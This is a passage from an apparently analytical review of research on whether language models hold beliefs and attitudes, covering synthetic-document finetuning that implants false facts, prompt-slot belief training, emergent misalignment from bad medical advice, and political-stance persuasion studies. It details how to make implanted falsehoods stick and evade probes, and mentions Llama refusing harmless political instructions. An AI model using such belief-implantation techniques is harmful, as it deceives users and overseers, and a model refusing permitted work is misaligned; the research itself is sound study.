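| Prompting | mostly | often gives way | mostly |
| AlphaEdit | seldom | seldom | seldom |
| Synthetic documents, three more plausible groups | mostly | mostly | mostly |
| Synthetic documents, egregious claims | less often | often gives way | less often |

With synthetic document finetuning, resistance seemed to be a good substitute for the other measures, since all three were high for plausible claims and lower for egregious ones. The measures diverged with prompting, where the model used the claim in its work and the probe classed the claim as true, but the model often dropped it when challenged. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly said that the Kansas amendment had failed, so the prompt had covered up its stored answer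 without changing it.

In this case, testing resistance revealed something the other two measures had missed. But the result partly reflects whether the claim is in the model's context or its weights. Telling a prompted model to ignore what it was taught means asking it to set aside a few paragraphs of text and use its stored answer. Training on the documents changes the stored answer itself, so a trained model given the same instruction has much less to go back to. As with Kumaran and colleagues' hidden first answers, resistance depends on what remains when the text in the context loses its influence.

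### Arguments, evidence and longer reasoning

Some of the arguments in the debates were poor. In the published debate about Kansas, the opponent argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow for an abortion ban to take effect immediately, but didn't mention that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. This gave neither model much reason to change its answer. The trained model praised the analysis and agreed that the matter was complicated, but kept stating that the amendment had passed. The prompted model apologised and called its own account problematic, but never stated that the amendment had failed.

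The researchers gave other models better evidence through a simulated web search that returned a full description of the world as it really is, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. When the search results supported the falsehood instead, the original model moved toward it by about as much for most kinds of claim. By this test, implanted claims were about as resilient as the knowledge they had replaced, and neither was very resilient. If these models' genuine beliefs give way to an authoritative web page, an implanted belief that never gave way would not resemble a genuine one.

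Longer reasoning had little effect on the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and instructed it to question the reliability of its knowledge. It switched sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that the usual advice is to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for questioning what they already believe.

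The model trained on the false law of gravity behaved less consistently. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars. But when asked to critique a passage that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. A single resistance score for this model would therefore depend on which challenge the researchers chose. The model was sometimes better at spotting the error when told that another language model had written the passage than when told that the passage was its own. This fits the earlier evidence that models favour answers attributed to them.

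The researchers also tried a stricter probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model, then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

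A model may still believe a claim that such a probe detects, because the probes seem to have relied partly on words of surprise, which were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. A probe could also miss an implanted falsehood that the model doesn't believe. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training on false facts makes true and false statements in general harder to separate in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their probes still recognised other true statements.

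### Repetition and variety

Because the researchers controlled the documents, they could also test what made the model believe a claim. They started with crude documents, some still containing placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents were more consistent with the description of the false world and when they supported it more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

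The model believed the claims about equally whether the documents cited famous experts, invented experts or nobody. Replacing the technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat on a few measures, but that revision changed much more than how authoritative the source seemed.

The most surprising result was that putting a warning at the top of the documents weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The warning described the text as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and a longer version identified the untrue parts. Yet a model asked whether such a document can be trusted easily identifies it as false.

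Documents that label their own claims as false are not evidence for those claims, so the model's belief here came from repeated exposure, as in the illusory truth effect. The implanted claim resists argument because the model has read it many times, whereas philosophers would expect a belief's resilience to depend on the evidence for it.

Belief in the claims generally appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. In another comparison, the researchers kept the amount of training the same but used only 2,000 different documents, repeating each about twenty times. The plausible claims took hold just as well, but belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

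They then fixed the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how different the documents were, from sets in which every document paraphrased the same description to sets written from many different instructions. Models trained on either kind of set gave the implanted answer about equally often when asked about the claim directly, but those trained on the varied documents were much better at using it in related tasks and estimates.

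This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that repetition and integration are different. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases gives the false answer readily but makes much less use of it. This is close to a deliberately produced frequency artifact. Converse's interviews or a simple factual quiz would not distinguish this model from the one trained on varied documents. Arguing with both models might not distinguish them either, since the paraphrases also contain reasons for the claim.

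Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to connect the claim with what it already knows. But some of the thousands of varied documents about very hot ovens presumably discuss how quickly the ovens wear out. When the model appears to infer something about maintenance costs, it could therefore be repeating an inference from its training documents. The researchers have all the documents, so they could check this by removing every one that mentions maintenance and training the model again.

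Equal exposure also makes the effect of the model's prior beliefs easier to see. The researchers measured the probability the original model gave to the false answer in a two-option question. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after training. The original model's rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a relatively poor predictor, so self-reports and operative measures are not interchangeable here either. The firmest old beliefs were apparently the hardest to replace, but their firmness may reflect how often the model had read the truth.

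### Models trained to believe the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the effect of synthetic document finetuning without training a new model for each claim. They trained one model on documents about many false claims. Before each document, they put its claim in a labelled slot in the system prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything in that slot as existing knowledge. They then filled the slot with claims that were not in the training documents. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B.

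A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, so each tenfold increase added about ten points. Adding documents about the same claims raised the rate less. In a separate test with 40 training claims, the rate on new claims was 21% with one document per claim and 32% with 500.

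The researchers also tried a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without citing the prompt. They warn that this could teach the model to stop citing the prompt without making it believe the claim any more strongly. Without this stage, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims after training on 1,000 or more. It acted on them without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time, so it seems to have mostly followed the prompt knowingly.

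In the resistance test, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, then said that it contradicted reliable sources, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model passed if it asserted the claim all three times. With the claim in its prompt, the original Qwen3-8B passed in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. The prompt-based model was clearly less resistant than models that had gone through synthetic document finetuning on a single claim, and it also did worse on questions that took the truth for granted. But it came close to those models on questions about consequences and rough estimates for most kinds of claim.

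However, a model can also fail this test by rejecting the claim before anyone argues against it. If one model accepts half of the claims and never retracts, and another accepts all of them and retracts half, both will pass 50% of the time. The original model's 0.6% may therefore reflect its first answers more than its resistance. Reporting the share of initially accepted claims that the model still accepted after both objections would separate resistance from initial acceptance.

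Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claim as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, and counted words like "false" or "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false claim in the slot, the original model averaged 0.534 such words. The prompt-based model averaged 0.013, and models trained on documents about the claim averaged 0.006. By this measure, both kinds of trained model accepted the claim to almost the same degree, although they differed in their resistance to counterargument.

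The count of words for falsity also did not predict which claims the prompt-based model would defend. Its rank correlation with how often the model kept each claim was +0.03. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to keep claims with higher counts less often. Training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. A low count may therefore partly reflect that the model has become worse at flagging falsehoods, or that training suppressed the signal.

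### Defending a claim out of local habit

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the models have learned only a local habit of defending a claim. Synthetic documents support the claim with invented studies and experts, and may dismiss the truth as outdated. A model that has learned to continue such text may answer any doubt about the claim with similar text. One of Sutradhar and Roger's published conversations looks like this. Their model had a slightly wrong founding date for Netflix in its prompt, and it answered both objections by repeating that the statement was accurate and that reputable sources confirmed it.

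A habit that narrow seems unlikely for the plausible claims in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. The models gave the implanted answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference. In scenarios where acting on a false claim would cause real harm, the trained models still went along with many of the subtle claims and the false reports of earlier events. A model that had only been told to pretend went along with them much less often.

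The researchers also deliberately produced a habit limited to one context. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claim. So training on a falsehood doesn't always change what a model says in other contexts, and the tests can detect when it hasn't.

Synthetic document finetuning may have changed more than the belief it was meant to implant. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real. Across 25 models, each trained on one false claim, the average was 34.3%. These models had become more credulous about things unrelated to the claim, which we would not expect if they had acquired only a local habit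 or one false belief.

None of this shows that a model's defence of a claim and its use of the claim have the same cause. An experimenter could test this by training one model on documents that constantly rely on the claim without arguing for it, and another on an equal amount of text that argues for the claim without drawing any consequences from it. If the first model still defended the claim, it would be doing so without having been trained on arguments for it. If the second model defended the claim just as well but didn't use it, then a model can resist counterarguments to a claim that has little effect on its other answers.

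In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer to this separation by comparing different kinds of training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, such as Darwin, and tested it on false claims that those figures would have accepted. One method used 300 answers written in character. Another, Open Character Training, used a written description of the character's voice and outlook, then had the model practice describing itself as that character. They also trained a version on bad medical advice, which makes the model harmful in areas far from medicine, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They tested this version on different claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

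The researchers made it look as if the model had just asserted each claim, then replied that many experts disagreed. They separately tested whether the model reasoned from the claim. They also used probes to measure how far training had moved certain false statements from the typical score for falsehoods (0) towards the typical score for truths (1).

| Training | Defends the claim | Reasons from it | Shift towards "true" |
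|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | +0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

Open Character Training had the strongest effect on resistance, but the bad medical advice had the strongest effect on both other measures. The comparison is rough, because the claims differed and the last shift is only for claims about historical evils, but it suggests that two kinds of training can make a model defend claims to about the same degree while changing its other responses by different amounts.

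A general refusal to back down doesn't explain these results. The model with Open Character Training defended only 13.5% of false claims that the character would have rejected, even though the topics were similar. The model trained on bad medical advice defended ordinary truths 35% of the time, less often than it defended the falsehoods. This gap is hard to read as a measure of confidence, unless the training left the model surer of the falsehoods than of ordinary facts. The model may instead have learned to be combative about the kind of claim a harmful character would make.

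Sturgeon and colleagues found that, within the models trained on 300 answers, the probe's score for a claim helped predict whether the model would defend it. The models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The average correlation was 0.21, which means the score accounted for about 4% of the variance. Whatever the probe measures is related to resistance, but whether a model defends a particular claim depends mostly on other factors.

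## Opinions on contested moral and political questions

A thoughtful person might well change their mind about school uniforms after hearing a good case against them, though no argument should persuade anyone that the Earth is flat. Questions like the one about uniforms have no agreed answer, so researchers can't score a model's resistance by counting the right answers it keeps and the corrections it accepts. That check separated selective models from rigid ones on exam questions. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition doesn't apply either, though their coherence and use conditions still do.

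Contested moral and political questions are the closest to what attitude researchers study, since much of the evidence on attitude strength in humans concerns issues such as abortion and capital punishment.

### Stability across wording, format and repetition

Early audits gave language models multiple-choice political questionnaires and mostly placed them left of centre. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) recount in *MILLSTONE* that Paul Röttger and colleagues found serious problems with this method in 2024. Models' answers changed when they could reply freely instead of having to choose an option, and even after small changes in wording that kept the same meaning. But in the same year, Jared Moore and colleagues found that large models answered value-laden questions fairly consistently across paraphrases, languages and question types, at times more consistently than people.

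Newer results suggest how both findings could be right. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire, with their answers to paraphrases. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, depending on the model and language, so models mostly agreed with the same statements in either wording. But the wording could still affect a model's overall score. GPT-3.5's economic score differed by 2.1 points between languages with the official wording, but hardly at all with the paraphrases.

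Wang and Koch found something similar when they reworded a sample of their moral dilemmas twice. Each model ranked the dilemmas in much the same order under every wording (correlations of at least 0.87), but it chose the same point on the seven-point scale under all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas. The models were responding to the content of the dilemmas, although many of their individual positions changed with the wording.

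Repeating a question exactly is a weaker test. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 43 models about bills before Congress, Supreme Court cases and survey questions. The median agreement between repeated answers was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But they had set the models to give their most probable answer, so asking again largely repeated the same computation, as it did in Tran's fresh chats. Shuffling the answer options was a more informative test, and it made little difference except in the smallest model.

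Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a model could look moderate overall because its partisan positions cancelled out. It might be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Many voters have a similar mixture of views, so a model's lack of a consistent ideology doesn't show that its individual stances are weak. The researchers asked the models to answer as a voter, judge or legislator, and they describe the results as positions expressed in a role, not as beliefs.

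A stance can also be steady in one format and change in another. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared several methods of reading a model's moral judgments from its replies. Variation between repeated answers had a correlation of only 0.25 with disagreement between the methods.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, account for the problem by testing each stance in seven ways. They show a model posts by politicians from 23 countries, then have it answer five multiple-choice questions about each post and write a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post. They leave a post out of the model's political profile if these three methods produce both support and opposition, or if no two of them agree. Some of the inconsistency may come from the measurement, because another model classifies the replies and comments, and its mistakes will make some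 steady stances look inconsistent. When people checked its work, it was right about 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments.

### MillStone: arguments for and against 107 issues

Triedman and Shmatikov built MillStone to measure how much arguments change a model's stance. They took 107 issues, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. For each issue, the site provides about five human-written arguments for each side. A language model rephrased each question neutrally as a choice between two positions.

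The models first answered without any arguments, then again after reading arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or an equal number for each side. Triedman and Shmatikov used six neutral wordings and asked each question 15 times. They call a model open-minded on an issue if two different sets of arguments lead it to different stances.

By itself this is undemanding, since a model that answered at random would meet it. They therefore also calculate a score. Let *p*₀ be the share of answers in favour when the model sees no arguments, and *p*ᶜ the share after it reads a set of arguments *c*. The score for an issue is

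(100/9) × Σ *w*ᶜ |*p*ᶜ − *p*₀|,

where the sum includes only those sets that change the model's majority answer. The weight *w*ᶜ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one split and 3 for balanced arguments. For example, if a model is 67% in favour at first and 14% in favour after reading three arguments against and one for, this set adds 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points to the score.

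The table shows the average scores. Four of the models answered only the ten issues on which the other five disagreed most.

| Model | All 107 issues | Ten most disputed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | – | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | – | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.19 | 6.57 |
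| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Grok 3 mini | – | 5.67 |

These scores are not as low as they look, because a score of 100 would mean that every set of arguments, including those on the model's own side, had moved it completely to the other side. Suppose a model starts out 100% in favour, always sides with the majority of the arguments, and keeps its original view when they are balanced. It would score (1 + 2)/9, or 33. If it started at 51% and behaved the same way, it would score only 17, because its view would have less room to move. A model can therefore score low because it had hardly any view to begin with, so the score doesn't measure attitude strength.

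Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions about removing historic statues as a model with no view would. It was evenly split when given no arguments, favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

Resistance is more meaningful where a model starts with a clear stance. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers when given no arguments. Five models were tested on every issue, and each had some issues where even one-sided arguments didn't move it. Scores were highest for issues about education and about law and order.

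Some shifts in opinion are hard to explain as the result of weighing arguments. After reading only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When the prompt also included one argument in favour, opposition fell to 6.7%. If the model was simply weighing the arguments, the one in favour must have been remarkably strong. The model may instead have taken the one-sided question to be about what the documents said, as GPT-5.5 apparently did with false sentences about films and people. If it already favoured the law, one supporting argument could have been enough for it to return to that view.

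MillStone's arguments give real reasons, so it tests resilience better than asking "are you sure?" does. But ProCon is a public website, and the models were probably trained on many of these arguments. Someone who had already weighed the usual arguments about school uniforms shouldn't change their mind much on hearing them again. If a model's stance does change much, its initial stance probably didn't reflect those arguments very well.

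### The size and source of the disagreement

How far a model moves also depends on how far the position being argued for is from its own. Wang and Koch gave eight models persuasive arguments for positions at different distances from their own. When the position was at most two steps away on a seven-point scale, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap on average. At four or more steps, they closed 7% to 24%. In 1961, Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland described a similar pattern in people, who accept other views within a range around their own. The same model may therefore seem more resistant when the argument is for a more extreme position.

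Adjusting for the arguments' rated persuasiveness, clarity and other features changed the effect of distance by only 3% to 19%, so worse arguments for the more distant positions probably don't explain most of it. The effect mostly disappeared when Wang and Koch replaced the dilemmas with factual questions, and they conclude that it is specific to moral judgment. However, the factual questions had yes-or-no answers at the two ends of the scale, and the points in between mean much less for a fact than for a dilemma. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether models treat morality differently.

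Models can also change their stance without any argument. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told models only how many of their peers disagreed with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o mini could change when only a minority did. Answers about core values, such as whether the model valued promoting green energy, were hard to change from yes to no but easy to change from no to yes. This asymmetry could come from a preference for saying yes as much as from a strongly held value. In MillStone, the five models tested on every issue also favoured the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of issues. A model that held the value strongly should defend it just as well when the question is reversed and defending it means saying no.

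The way a debate is organised can make the same model look both stubborn and compliant. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) estimated how strongly models tended to repeat their own verdicts on moral dilemmas and to follow verdicts other models had given earlier in the same round. The GPT model ranked highest on both, with odds ratios of 8.31 for repeating its own verdicts and 9.20 for following others. Claude's odds ratios were 4.39 and 1.03, so it was less likely to repeat its own verdicts but hardly followed the other models.

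A model may change its answer after a disagreement for reasons other than the disagreement. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on one set of exam questions and 39% on another when it reconsidered them without seeing anyone else's answer. Studies of debates about opinions also need to measure how often a model changes its answer without any disagreement, particularly because it has even less reason to settle on one answer when none is correct.

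### Ideological depth

In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) looked for ideological depth in two small post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. By their definition, a model has depth if it can follow political instructions without failing and its activations contain many distinct political concepts. In earlier work, they had instead treated a model's ability to keep defending its position under argument as a sign of deep belief.

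The models answered 126 questions that each had a liberal and a conservative answer. They answered as themselves, as a liberal and as a conservative, and in each case were given no argument, a liberal argument or a conservative one. The assigned role affected the answers more than the arguments did. Gemma could answer from either side, but Llama often refused when it had to play a conservative or was given conservative arguments.

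Kabir and colleagues then pushed the models' activations in a liberal or conservative direction. Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45% to nearly 100%, while Llama's stayed between 80% and 96%. If resistance were the sign of ideological depth, Llama would have more of it than Gemma. The researchers suggested in the abstract of their first version, from August 2025, that resistance and refusals pointed to a more entrenched ideology, but in the abstract of the November revision they attribute refusals of harmless political instructions to a lack of capability.

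The main evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. By the researchers' main count, Gemma had about 7.3 times as many political features as Llama, but by another of their methods it had twice as many (334 against 167). Llama's autoencoder was also fitted to its base model, so it may have missed features that arose in post-training.

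Disabling Gemma's 71 most prominent political features made it refuse much more often. The researchers take this to show that missing political concepts can cause refusals, though they accept that some of the failures may reflect more general damage to the model. Disabling 71 unrelated features would show how much of the effect comes from such damage. It would still be hard to say why Llama refuses, because Llama and Gemma come from different companies and differ in their safety training as well as their features.

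Having many political features seems closer to knowledge than to conviction. Krosnick et al. found that knowledge is a separate attribute of human attitudes. A debate coach, for example, may know both sides of an issue well without holding strong views on it. Gemma was better than Llama at taking the conservative side, but its answers in that role varied more when it faced arguments. The same models can therefore rank in opposite orders under the two meanings of depth.

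### Debating for and against a measured stance

Another approach is to test whether a model argues better for its own side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

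Each model may have been inconsistent on far fewer than half of the questions, even though more than half were lost. If the four models were equally and independently inconsistent, a rate of 17% each would be enough to lose 53% of the questions (1 − 0.83⁴ = 0.53). On the remaining questions, their answers hardly varied. GPT-4o's average entropy over six repetitions was 0.0124, the same as if one of the six answers differed on four of the 145 questions and all the others matched.

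Carro and colleagues then described to each model a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's prior belief, and asked which side it would defend to that judge. The models often chose the judge's side, but they rarely departed from their earlier stance when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

Under the earlier test by Kabir and colleagues, such a switch could count as a sign of shallow belief. Carro and colleagues object that the prompt had told the model to persuade the judge, so keeping its prior belief conflicted with doing the task. This seems right. A barrister who argues for a client hasn't shown that their own convictions are weak, and the models mostly kept their stance when the prompt didn't describe a judge for them to please. The objection is weaker when a model answers as itself and only reads a counterargument, because nobody has given it a reason to argue for the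 other side.

The same reasoning applies when a model holds its position. The debate rules forbade the models to concede, and each model argued both sides of the same question. A model could therefore defend a position for three rounds even if it gave the opposite answer whenever the researchers asked for its own view.

In the debates, two models argued for three rounds each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, now with no assigned personality, chose the more convincing side. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior belief. The same was true when a model had no opponent and only answered the judge's questions.

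But those positions may have been easier to defend. The questions included whether a student should look up answers during an online exam and whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. Most debaters would do better arguing against cheating and lying, whatever they believed. Carro and colleagues had the models swap sides, which makes it fair to compare one model with another but doesn't make the two sides equally easy to defend.

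The side a model defended seems to have strongly affected whether it won. When the two models wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. Suppose the judge picks its favoured side 85% of the time, and that side matches the debaters' prior belief on 90% of questions. The side they believe in would then win 78% of debates (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), even if belief had no effect on how well they argued.

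GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against that model's prior belief, without being told which were which. However, it tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may require more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds. The side the model disbelieves may also be harder to defend and so need more evidence. Either way, a well-made argument is not a reliable sign that a model holds the view it defends.

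### Whether agreement between the measures would show an attitude

If some of a model's stances survived rewording, withstood arguments and came with more persuasive defences, while the others did none of these, that would be better evidence of an attitude-like state than any one of the measures. That would also be closer agreement between measures than psychologists usually find among the attributes of strong human attitudes. These studies can't show whether models have this pattern, because each study measures only part of it. Carro and colleagues, for instance, kept only the stable stances, so they couldn't test whether stability predicts persuasiveness.

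One-sided training text could also be a simpler explanation for why the three measures agree. Most of what people have written about cheating in exams presumably condemns it. A model trained on that text would condemn cheating however the question was worded, resist arguments for it, and argue better against it than for it. It would score high on all three measures whether or not it had an attitude of its own.

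Issues on which models disagree are therefore more useful. MillStone found 12 issues where the share of answers in favour differed by more than 80 percentage points between models. Claude Opus 4, for example, strongly opposed school uniforms, unlike all the other models. If it was also harder to persuade on this issue, and argued against uniforms more convincingly than equally capable models that supported them did, the ease of defending that side couldn't explain the result. This would support an attitude-like state, at least in what the model writes, though a strong attitude should also affect what it does.

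### Refusals and trained neutrality

Developers train some models to avoid taking sides on political questions, which affects all of these measures. A model that always replies that reasonable people disagree will look perfectly stable and impossible to persuade, although it has stated no opinion that could change.

Refusals can raise or lower a model's apparent consistency. Kabir and colleagues attribute Llama's more consistent answers on some topics partly to its refusals. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored lowest of any model on consistency of sentiment when asked to write a paragraph on political subjects. The paper attributes this low score to a trained pattern of refusal.

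In MillStone, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side in 83.3% of its answers about gun control and 74.4% about reparations for slavery. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. This makes changes in its stance hard to interpret. If it refuses 83% of the time and supports gun control in 10% of its answers, even arguments against gun control could raise its support to 20% simply because it has started to answer. Opus 4 shifted in the opposite direction to the arguments 26 times, far more than most of the other models, and Triedman and Shmatikov attribute this to its refusals. The refusals may also partly explain its high open-mindedness score, if a change from refusing to answering counts as a change of stance.

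Debates can also make a neutral model appear to hold a view. Carro and colleagues told the models not to be neutral when asking for their stance. A model that would normally decline to take sides had to choose one, and the researchers recorded its choice as a prior belief. A model with no preference might argue both sides equally well, but a skilled debater with strong views might do the same.

MillStone's balanced arguments offer a way to test whether a model that refuses to give an opinion has one. Opus 4, for example, might stop refusing after reading equal numbers of arguments for and against gun control. If it then favours the same side in every wording and with different selections of arguments, it probably already had a preference when it was refusing. If its answers split evenly or change with the selection of arguments, it may not have had one.

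## Whether a changed statement changes what the model does

Most of the evidence on contested questions comes from asking models for their views. Psychologists expect a strong attitude to affect behaviour as well, and rewording the question doesn't test that. As with people's voting, what a model says could be a poor guide to what it does. A language model can act by making a tool call, which instructs other software to do something such as book a flight or record a decision. It can also act by making a choice that depends on the disputed claim, or through the way it carries out a longer task, as when Slocum and colleagues' models wrote oven code around a false baking temperature.

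### Persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured a model's statements and actions before and after it had talked or read at length. They call the model's answer to a question about its view its stated belief, and its choice among available actions its behaviour. If *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *c* the text that has built up in the conversation, a shift in stated belief is a change from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where ∅ means that no text has built up. A shift in behaviour is the same change with an action *a* in place of *y*.

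In the deliberate conditions, a second model either debated the first or spent up to ten rounds trying to persuade it with a set technique, such as giving information or appealing to empathy. They argued about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and another had refused on safety grounds. In the incidental conditions, the model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* or Marx's *Capital*, or researched the work on the web, without anyone trying to persuade it. The researchers then compared its stances on 51 policy questions with its earlier ones.

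The table gives the percentage of statements that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of giving information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
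| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Persuasion changed GPT-5's statements far more often than its actions, but it changed Claude Sonnet 4's actions more often than its statements. The paper's abstract describes the changes in behaviour as aligned with the changes in stated belief, but its results section describes them as partially misaligned, which fits the figures better.

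These totals don't show whether a model changed its words and its actions on the same items. If both measures covered the same items, GPT-5 changed what it said but not what it did on at least 29.4% of them after persuasion (72.7 − 43.3). After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed what it did but not what it said on at least 15.1%, and GPT-5 could have changed both on anywhere from zero to 40.6%.

### How many of the changes were chance

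Geng and colleagues don't report how often a model's action changed when nothing happened between its two choices. If a model chooses one of two actions 70% of the time, two independent choices will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases, about the rate at which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their actions after a debate.

That rate also hardly depended on how the other model argued. Across debate and the five persuasion techniques, GPT-5 changed between 40.0% and 43.9% of its actions, although it changed between 54.7% and 72.7% of its statements. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because random changes in action would have occurred at the same rate however long the conversation lasted. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, the two models' statements mostly changed early, while the rate of changed actions kept rising. A short test could therefore show a change only in a model's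 statements when a longer one would also show a change in its actions.

The figures for individual books help distinguish random changes from the books' influence. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its actions whichever book it read, which looks like a constant rate of random variation. Grok 4 changed 23% to 70% of its actions after reading conservative works and 10% to 23% after progressive ones. (These figures average 32.5%, although the paper's summary gives 23.3%.) The models' answers already leaned progressive, so conservative works could shift them further.

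For at least Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the texts that changed more statements also tended to change more actions. Across the 14 works, the correlation between the shares of changed statements and changed actions was about 0.8 for these two models, 0.6 for GPT-5 and almost zero for Gemini. Specific arguments may have had little effect on the statements. When the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to the policy questions, the number of changed statements did not consistently fall. The models may have picked up the general outlook of what they had read and answered and acted in keeping with it.

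Some of the actions are also hard to tell apart from statements. One dilemma concerns a street performance that lacks a permit for amplified sound. To measure stated belief, the researchers asked the model whether the city should allow the performance. To measure behaviour, they asked nearly the same question, telling the model that it was a city official and asking what it would decide.

The tool calls are better evidence, but they reveal a stance only if the task leaves the model a choice. In one task, the model ran a border checkpoint using software to list, inspect and decide on applications. It refused entry to an applicant without documents, and another model classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. But the rules required the refusal, so an officer who favoured looser controls might have made the same decision.

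### A changed opinion followed by unrelated work

A changed stance might also affect work on an unrelated subject. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, using agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. An agent first chose between two opposing claims, such as that university tenure should stay as it is or that it should be reformed or abolished. It then read one persuasive sentence for the other side, said whether it agreed, restated the stance in its own words and gave a consideration it would apply in future.

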